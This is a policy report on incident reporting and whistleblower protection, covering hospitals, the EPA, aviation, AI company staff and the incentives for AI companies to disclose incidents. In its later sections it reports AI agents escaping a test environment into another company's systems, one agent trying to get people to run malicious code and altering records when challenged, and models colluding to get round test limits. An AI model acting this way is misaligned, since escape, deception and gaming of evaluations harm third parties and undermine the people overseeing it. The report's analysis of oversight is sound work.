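New York State requires hospitals to report adverse events, in which care harms a patient. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, runs a voluntary national system for reporting the most serious cases. According to an analysis cited in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), the state system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, while the voluntary one received 176 reports from New York over a similar period.

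Dixon and Frase conclude that voluntary reporting misses a great deal. Some of the gap probably comes from the Joint Commission's narrower definition, which covers only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, but a ratio of more than 60 to 1 is hard to explain without widespread under-reporting.

ASRS is voluntary too, so the absence of a legal duty cannot be the whole explanation. A hospital that reports to the Joint Commission gives evidence of its own failure to the body that decides whether to accredit it, whereas a pilot who reports to ASRS tells a body with no such power and gets immunity in return. Pilots also describe their own experiences, while a hospital's report may need approval from managers and lawyers who did not witness the incident.

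Fear of lawsuits affects individual doctors as well. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were safe from legal discovery, the process by which opposing lawyers obtain documents. The survey measured only what doctors said they would do, and they may simply have liked the idea of legal protection, but the result is consistent with the pilots' demand for use immunity.

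In 2001, New York used its data to write new protocols to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Reported cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance, and fewer reports do not always mean fewer errors. Even when hospitals are legally required to report errors, the regulator depends on staff telling the hospital about them.

These figures don't show whether hospital staff learned what happened to their reports. Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting to ASRS if they saw no results, which is why NASA replies to each person within days. If the same is true in hospitals, staff who hear nothing back will eventually stop reporting, however good their legal protection. That is uncertain, because most of the public servants in the Australian survey who had reported said they would probably do so again.

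### Companies that report their own violations

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy that waives or reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Companies still have to repay any money they saved by breaking the rules, so that it does not pay to break them on purpose and confess later. In 2005, about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation under the policy, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000.

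According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), companies may prefer not to look for violations at all, because they fear that an internal audit will make the regulator more likely to find out, for instance from a disgruntled employee who knows the results. The study also found that the violations companies did disclose were typically minor and concerned paperwork more often than pollution.

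The incentives help to explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late form would bring a fine of 10 and costs 1 to put right, while a leaking chimney would bring a fine of 100 and costs 60 to put right. A company that discloses a violation pays only to correct it. A company that keeps quiet pays both the fine and the cost of correction if the EPA catches it, and nothing otherwise. Disclosing the late form is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above 1/11, or about 9%. For the chimney, the chance has to be above 60/160, or about 38%. Because the EPA already waives the whole fine, it would have to inspect more often or fine more heavily to encourage the more serious disclosure.

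In *Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel built a dataset of companies' use of the EPA's policy to compare scrutiny and legal protection as predictors of disclosure. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for extra attention. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state laws granting immunity increased disclosure, but no evidence of an increase from "audit privilege", which keeps a company's own audit documents out of court.

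This suggests that organisations report their own violations partly because they expect the regulator to find them. But inspectors tend to visit facilities they already suspect, which have more to disclose, so the link between inspections and self-reporting may overstate the effect of scrutiny.

Another comparison matched 551 companies that had used the policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that the EPA had caught violating environmental law, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions had increased disclosure. But its design makes an effect hard to detect. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the second group had probably been inspected more often than a typical company that kept quiet. A similar analysis of clean-air violations found that companies were more likely to disclose if their industry had a high inspection rate in their region,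 which is some evidence that the general threat of inspection matters.

Guerrero and Innes tracked pollution by industries in different US states from 1989 to 2003, as the states adopted different laws on audit privilege and immunity. Audit privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution when they faced little penalty for violations they confessed. Audit privilege may therefore lead companies to find and fix problems without telling the regulator, in which case the number of disclosures would not show the law's benefit.

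### What regulators can require

Governments can also require companies to report. The nine industries Wei and Heim cover are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which mostly cover severe harm such as deaths and serious injuries. Agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the voluntary systems, which are meant for learning. Few systems combine the two, because companies hesitate to volunteer information to a body that may fine them.

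A legal duty to report can bring in a lot of information. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers with such a duty supplied 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. Dixon and Frase give the example of the US road safety regulator, which between 2016 and 2021 investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies in 2021 to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years. These figures exaggerate the effect of the order because they compare investigations with reports, and because more of these cars were on the road by then.

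A duty to report has to be precise, or companies will avoid it. Some US states required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the key needed to read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite. If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, the regulator may receive more trivial reports than it can read.

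Near-miss reporting is harder to enforce. An incident that hurt nobody often leaves no lawsuit or wreckage, so the regulator has little chance of discovering that someone hid it, and a penalty for concealment has little force. Regulators therefore depend on voluntary reports to learn about near misses. A system confined to serious injuries would miss most of what staff can learn from, since one hospital study found that 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

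No single recipient hears about every incident. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting for this reason, though companies may then have to fill in many forms. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

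### Pairing a learner with an enforcer

A powerful recipient attracts reports from people who want it to stop somebody else, provided they feel safe from the person they accuse. Organisations may also report themselves to it if they expect it to discover the problem anyway and to be more lenient if they report it first. But a powerful recipient deters people from reporting their own mistakes when nobody else is likely to find out. A promise of immunity can encourage them to report, but only if they believe it.

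Separating learning from enforcement gives people a place to report their own mistakes, while leaving the regulator free to punish what it discovers itself. In aviation, NASA learns from the reports and the FAA enforces the rules, and they share information about hazards without names. The separation also lets people report problems the regulator has caused, as at Las Vegas. Regulators can be reluctant to ask for such reports because the reports may make them look bad.

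A body that collects reports to learn from them still needs the enforcement agency to take its findings seriously. In 1979, Bond said that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought they had learned nothing significant from ASRS that they didn't already know. Some pilots suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken ASRS because its findings contradicted the agency's own. NASA could put pressure on the FAA by publishing its findings. A body that could neither publish its findings nor compel action would have a low *p* and might eventually stop receiving reports.

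The arrangement may also suit some industries better than others. Removing a pilot's name usually hides the person because there are many thousands of pilots. In an industry with five large companies, readers could often guess which one a report described. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, partly because competition discourages developers from sharing information.

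The type of immunity determines how much enforcement the regulator gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 pilots break a rule by accident and the FAA would catch five of them without any reports. If transactional immunity persuades 60 of the 100 to report, and the five are as likely to report as the rest, the FAA gives up three penalties and receives 60 explanations. If use immunity would persuade only 40 to report, the FAA keeps all five penalties but receives 20 fewer explanations. Those 20 explanations are probably worth more than three penalties, unless pilots become careless because they know that reporting will protect them. The 1979 compromise limited that risk by excluding deliberate violations and people the FAA had previously found in violation.

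## How staff of AI companies raise concerns

An engineer who reports a concern about a new AI model may be easier to identify than a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA. The pilot is one of many thousands who file reports, while the engineer may be one of a handful of people who have seen the test results. There may also be no law that covers the danger, and few outsiders may understand it. Being fired could cost the engineer more than a nurse earns in several years.

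Many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a more recent example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies and most state laws cover only reports of violations.

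Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, that people outside AI companies rarely understand the technology or the companies' culture, so employees are much better placed than regulators to spot risks. Even insiders disagree about which test results are alarming. An employee who notices a problem may therefore doubt both that it is serious and that the recipient of a report could judge whether it is.

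Safety teams can also be so small that leaving a report unsigned does little to hide who wrote it. xAI's safety organisation reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

High pay makes dismissal expensive for staff of AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (about $245,000 to $317,000) in shares. Shares usually vest (become the employee's to keep) gradually, and an employee who leaves loses any that have not vested. An engineer with two years of shares left to vest would lose roughly $490,000 to $635,000 on top of salary. US courts would probably let someone who won a retaliation case recover lost shares, but few statutes explicitly provide for this.

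High pay can also reduce *c*, the harm retaliation would do to staff. Engineers with large savings and offers from rival companies can survive a dismissal more easily than most workers, so *c* may be smaller than the dollar figures suggest. People on work visas are in a worse position, because dismissal can force them to leave the country before a court hears their claim.

Safety researchers, the people who know most about an AI company's safety problems, can have a weaker legal claim to whistleblower protection because reporting them is part of their normal duties. In some US states, an employer can argue that an employee who reported a problem as part of their job was not whistleblowing.

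### What insiders say

Most of the evidence about AI insiders comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection and helps insiders find lawyers. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote both of the works on law cited above. AIWI has a cause to promote, and the staff who talk to it are probably more likely than others to distrust their employer.

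In 2025, AIWI interviewed current and former staff of companies that build the most advanced models. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, and others that it would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, so the interviews cannot establish how common these beliefs are.

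Another insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the whistleblowing procedure. Asking how to report a problem reveals that someone may have one to report, so a policy that staff can read without asking protects their identity. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that a different interviewee wanted a channel where sharing information would be "both authorized and appropriate". AI staff handle trade secrets every day, and this person seems to have wanted permission as much as secrecy or a powerful recipient.

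AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns people might raise, what discourages them from doing so, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they could use. AIWI plans to publish a report but has not released any results yet.

Like the operator of an anonymous hotline, AIWI has to check that survey respondents are genuine without learning who they are. It relies on careful recruitment and questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the form, and this inconsistency could put off the most cautious employees.

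### What insiders have done

In April 2026, AIWI published six cases of named whistleblowers. According to AIWI, all six tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in every case.

| Whistleblower | Company | Concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that barred former staff from criticising the company | OpenAI backed down |
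| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Evidence that the company hid harm its products caused | Influence on EU and UK online safety laws |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Executives blocking research on AI risks | Lost her job; Google restructured its AI ethics work |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned; Google dropped the project |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features |
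| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Vehicle safety | A recall of 2 million vehicles; won two legal cases but remains unemployed |

Like Beri and Baker's sample, these cases are weak evidence of the usual chance of success. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, all from public sources. The six discussed here come from several kinds of technology company, and only Kokotajlo worked for one whose main business was building frontier models. Krupski received about £10,000 from his legal victories, so winning under a protection law may not restore a career.

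The other 16 cases involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request.

AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure. The two sets are hard to compare, because the named cases unfolded over several years and the anonymous ones all came from press reports within 12 months. AIWI also defines a case loosely. One of the 16 is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms, and another is OpenAI's own search for leakers. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. The collection would not include reports that insiders made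 only to a manager or a regulator, so it cannot show that insiders prefer journalists.

The cases show why staff might take a concern to a journalist. A newspaper can act within days and draw the attention of bodies with legal powers, though it cannot fine anyone itself. After the press published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the US Senate opened an investigation. However, the law protects people who go to the press much less than people who go to a regulator.

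AI staff also criticise their industry openly, which is unusual. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Mikita Balesni posted in September 2026, while working at OpenAI, that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Both lost their jobs within weeks, for disputed reasons. Staff seem to risk much less by sharing opinions about the whole field than by disclosing specific facts about a particular model, but regulators need those facts.

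### Disputes at OpenAI

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. He refused, putting at risk about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to a post on the forum LessWrong that AIWI cites, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

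A promise of this kind deters former employees, who should otherwise have the least to fear from raising concerns because they cannot be sacked and normally keep their vested shares. The agreement made raising concerns riskier for them.

In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators, and that it published its policy on raising concerns that October. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, that its agreements let people speak to regulators and contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides agree not to criticise each other.

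OpenAI has also looked for the sources of leaks. In April 2024, it reportedly sacked two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes. A February 2026 case in AIWI's collection concerns a special version of ChatGPT, built by OpenAI's security team, that had access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it searched for employees who had had access to the same information.

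Such a tool makes it much easier to draw up a list of suspects. An investigator no longer has to read thousands of messages to find out who knew a fact, so even a minor leak may be worth tracing. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, and the same search would find an employee selling them to a competitor.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

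OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged debate about safety. It gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

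The researchers dispute this. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything. In a commentary by Turner, Scorah and Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

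Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's version is accurate, the dismissals could discourage reporting, because colleagues do not know exactly what the three did wrong and may avoid a much wider range of conduct. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid, but nobody has surveyed the staff who remain.

When dismissal would be a severe loss, a small change in its perceived risk can change whether someone reports a concern. Suppose that in the illustrative model the loss from dismissal, *c*, is 500, the value of a fix is 100 and the effort of reporting is 3. An engineer who thinks an outside evaluator has a one-in-five chance of getting a problem fixed expects a benefit of 20 from reporting. If the engineer puts the risk of dismissal at 1%, the expected loss, including effort, is 8, so the engineer reports. At 4%, the expected loss is 23, and the engineer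 keeps quiet.

### The available channels

The main channels differ most in what the recipient can do and whom the law protects.

| Channel | Recipient's power | Knowledge of AI | Familiarity | Anonymity | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own channel | Can halt a project, but managers may be responsible | High | Mixed | Usually offered, but weak in small teams | Depends on state or country |
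| EU AI Office | Fines and information requests | Specialist staff and expert panel | Low outside Europe | Yes, with two-way messages | Mainly people with contracts under EU law |
| California Attorney General | Clear when a company breaks the law | Law requires none | Employers must tell covered staff | Law does not guarantee it | Broadest for "covered" employees |
| New York Attorney General | Civil lawsuits, with more powers from January 2027 | New unit, still hiring | New | Yes | Includes legal but dangerous conduct |

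The ratings for familiarity are the least certain, since no survey has asked AI staff which of these channels they know.

### Company channels

The company's own staff can understand a report, check it and often stop the problem the same day. Most concerns probably never reach a formal channel, because researchers argue about risks during their work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI described their formal policies to the Future of Life Institute. All four said that the people who handle reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking for approval, and all four allowed anonymous reports. xAI did not specify any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, while the other three also covered breaches of the company's own safety framework and credible safety concerns where no rule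 was broken.

On this point the companies' policies are broader than most laws, and they fill the gap criticised in the 2024 letter. But each employer writes and interprets its own promise. AIWI points out that the promise helps a dismissed employee in court only if the policy gives them an enforceable right.

According to the survey, OpenAI and xAI set no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the result. Transformer notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the reporter sued. The companies supplied the survey answers themselves, so the survey doesn't show how the policies work in practice.

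Of the six companies that AIWI examined in summer 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to do the same. AIWI rated the companies' openness, not the quality of their channels. One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Koch, who did not name it. The letter suggests some reluctance to discuss the subject, though the company may also have objected to an outside group contacting its staff.

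### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, calls it the world's first for AI specialists. Anyone who learned of a problem through work can use it, including contractors, suppliers and people outside Europe.

Reporters use an anonymous two-way inbox. According to AIWI, three members of staff receive the reports and need the reporter's consent before they pass on identifying details. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These terms address the fears of being exposed and of getting no reply, but AIWI says it cannot verify how well they work. The Office also has a separate complaints tool, which requires a name and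 contact details (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

When the EU AI Office's whistleblower channel opened, the Office could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and EU protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act. Both changed on 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that the Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, covers such reports from that date. To be protected, a reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the law, warns that some member states may be slow to put this protection into effect.

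The protection applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in California can send a report but has to rely on secrecy or US law for protection. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection through the SEC if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. Seeking that protection requires a separate procedure and probably a lawyer.

The Office can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, some about the safety and security of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Routine requests, like random inspections, can help hide the fact that someone has reported a concern.

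The Office's capacity and will to act are harder to judge. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though it can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. Talks may fix a problem faster than a fine would, but staff whose managers have already promised to look into a problem may have little confidence in a regulator that starts by talking to the same managers.

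### California's SB 53

California is home to about two-thirds of the 50 leading AI companies, so its law affects more AI staff than most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans companies that have trained, or started to train, the largest models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law's own transparency and incident-reporting rules. The ban also covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

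Under SB 53, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft causes injury or loss of property, and a loss of control that injures someone. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, says the definition could be read widely, to include everyone who works on information security because they help to prevent theft of the weights, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

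Early drafts of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the definition of who was covered in early September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do much of the safety testing.

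Other employees still have the protection of California's general whistleblower law, but only when they report a violation, such as a violation of SB 53. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties might see a model deceive the company's monitoring systems in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If the company fails to report this to the state on time, it breaks the law and the engineer can safely report the violation. If the company files its report and then carries on, the engineer has no clear protection for telling the Attorney General that the danger remains.

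The definition of catastrophic risk is also demanding. The danger must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and it must arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
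- it escapes the control of its developer or user

An employee who foresees 30 deaths, or a huge cyberattack that a person directs, does not meet this test. Few people could estimate the number of casualties from a new AI model with any confidence. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", but LawAI thinks the threshold will still put people off reporting.

The law is stronger in its remedies than in its scope. The burden of proof shifts to the employer, as under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million.

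The dismissals at OpenAI illustrate the limits of SB 53. It protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's warnings to his own managers might be protected, but only if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and he would have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

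Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses. This gives the board a chance to learn of complaints that managers would rather hide. But LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the reporter. If only covered employees can use the channel, a company that interprets "covered employee" narrowly also has fewer people to consider when trying to identify the reporter.

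It is unclear what the Attorney General would do with a report about a danger that breaks no law, since LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. SB 53 therefore offers its best protection for reports that nobody clearly has the power to act on. Both agencies will also need AI expertise, which the law does not require them to have.

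### New York's portal

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the office already has the power to sue companies over poor data security, hacking and fraud. From 1 January 2027, it will also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

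James announced a specialist AI unit on 17 November. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical help with investigations across the office. The unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), so a report sent now may reach people who are new to the subject.

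New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal and threatens only one person. But New York's law may not help someone employed in California. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger made to California's Attorney General or federal authorities, but probably not those made to another state's prosecutor. A Californian engineer may therefore not be legally protected when reporting to the recipient that publicises itself most energetically.

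### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reduce this dependence on location. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The Act was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

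The bill would protect current and former staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect contractors, at least in the version attached to the defence bill. People would have six years to file a claim, compared with 30 days under the federal workplace safety law. Companies could not force staff to agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

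Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far, though they want further changes. It offers no rewards, and its main purpose is to stop retaliation. It would lower *s* and *c* for many people but do little to give them a recipient who understands AI and can act, so Beri and Baker also propose a specialist office. Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, say that an agency with the power to act on reports is equally important.

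### How many reports arrive

No AI company or regulator, including the EU AI Office and New York's Attorney General, has published the number of reports it has received from AI staff. In 2025, AIWI found that none of the major companies published data on how their internal channels performed.

California will probably be the first to publish information about concerns raised by staff of AI companies. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report on disclosures from covered employees, starting on or after 1 January 2027. It will cover only disclosures the office has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would endanger a reporter's confidentiality. Because so few people work in the industry, this confidentiality rule may not leave much detail in the report.

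A low total would be as hard to interpret as it is for company hotlines, and in California it might also mean that staff did not know whether the law covered them. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies also publish the outcome of cases and how long each took. Those figures would be more useful than the total to people deciding whether to report, because they give some idea of how likely a report is to lead to a fix.

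## What leads AI companies to report incidents

A company that hides an incident takes the risk that outsiders will notice it or that its staff will report it. Reporting channels for insiders can therefore affect what companies disclose even when nobody uses them. No study has measured how AI companies decide whether to disclose an incident. The evidence consists of the laws that apply to them, their likely incentives and the incidents that came to light in 2026, which exclude any that companies kept hidden.

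### What a company stands to lose

Disclosing an incident can bring a lawsuit. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI after the company's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Disclosure also brings bad publicity, and it can help rivals, because a useful account of an incident explains how the company tests its models and which safeguards failed.

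If the company says nothing and nobody finds out, it avoids all of this. If somebody does find out, it faces the same lawsuits and headlines and also has to explain the silence. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing, *F* the cost if somebody else reveals the incident first, and *q* the chance that somebody does. A company that cares only about these costs discloses if

**q × F > D**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing an incident would cost a company $30 million and being found out would cost it $100 million. The company should disclose if it thinks the chance of being found out is above 30%. A $1 million fine for concealment lowers that threshold only to 29.7%. A regulator could lower it further by keeping reports secret. If a confidential report would cost the company only $15 million, the threshold falls to 15%.

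Insiders affect *q*, the chance that somebody reveals the incident. Suppose 20 employees know about it, each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and there is a separate 10% chance that a victim or researcher discovers it. Then *q* is about 26%, and the company keeps quiet. If a safer channel or a more effective recipient raises each employee's chance to 3%, *q* rises to 51% and the company discloses, even though no employee has used the channel. This calculation treats the employees' decisions as independent, which exaggerates the effect if they all fear the same manager.

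The company could respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees know, each with a 3% chance of speaking, *q* falls back to 23% and the company again does better by staying silent. Limiting who knows also makes it harder for the company to learn from the incident, so a good insider channel could in principle make a secretive company worse at safety.

Outsiders have revealed some incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an account of an incident during its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to KRDO, the agent sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code, and altered earlier records when somebody challenged it. Anthropic replied that the conditions were "deliberately permissive", with safeguards removed. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную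 наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research lab, found a primitive, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

Companies also have to decide what counts as an incident. After models colluded to share answers and get round the limits of their test environment, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks. Until companies agree on a standard, a company that reports more incidents than its rivals looks more dangerous, even if its models behave better.

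### Legal duties

California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The table lists the main terms.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53), in force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act), from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
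| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk, in force | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Mostly for member states to set |

In both California and New York, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York it must also report to the new office, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, bringing them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE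 Act*. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

The EU's AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice does set deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this reporting duty, but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as AI used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

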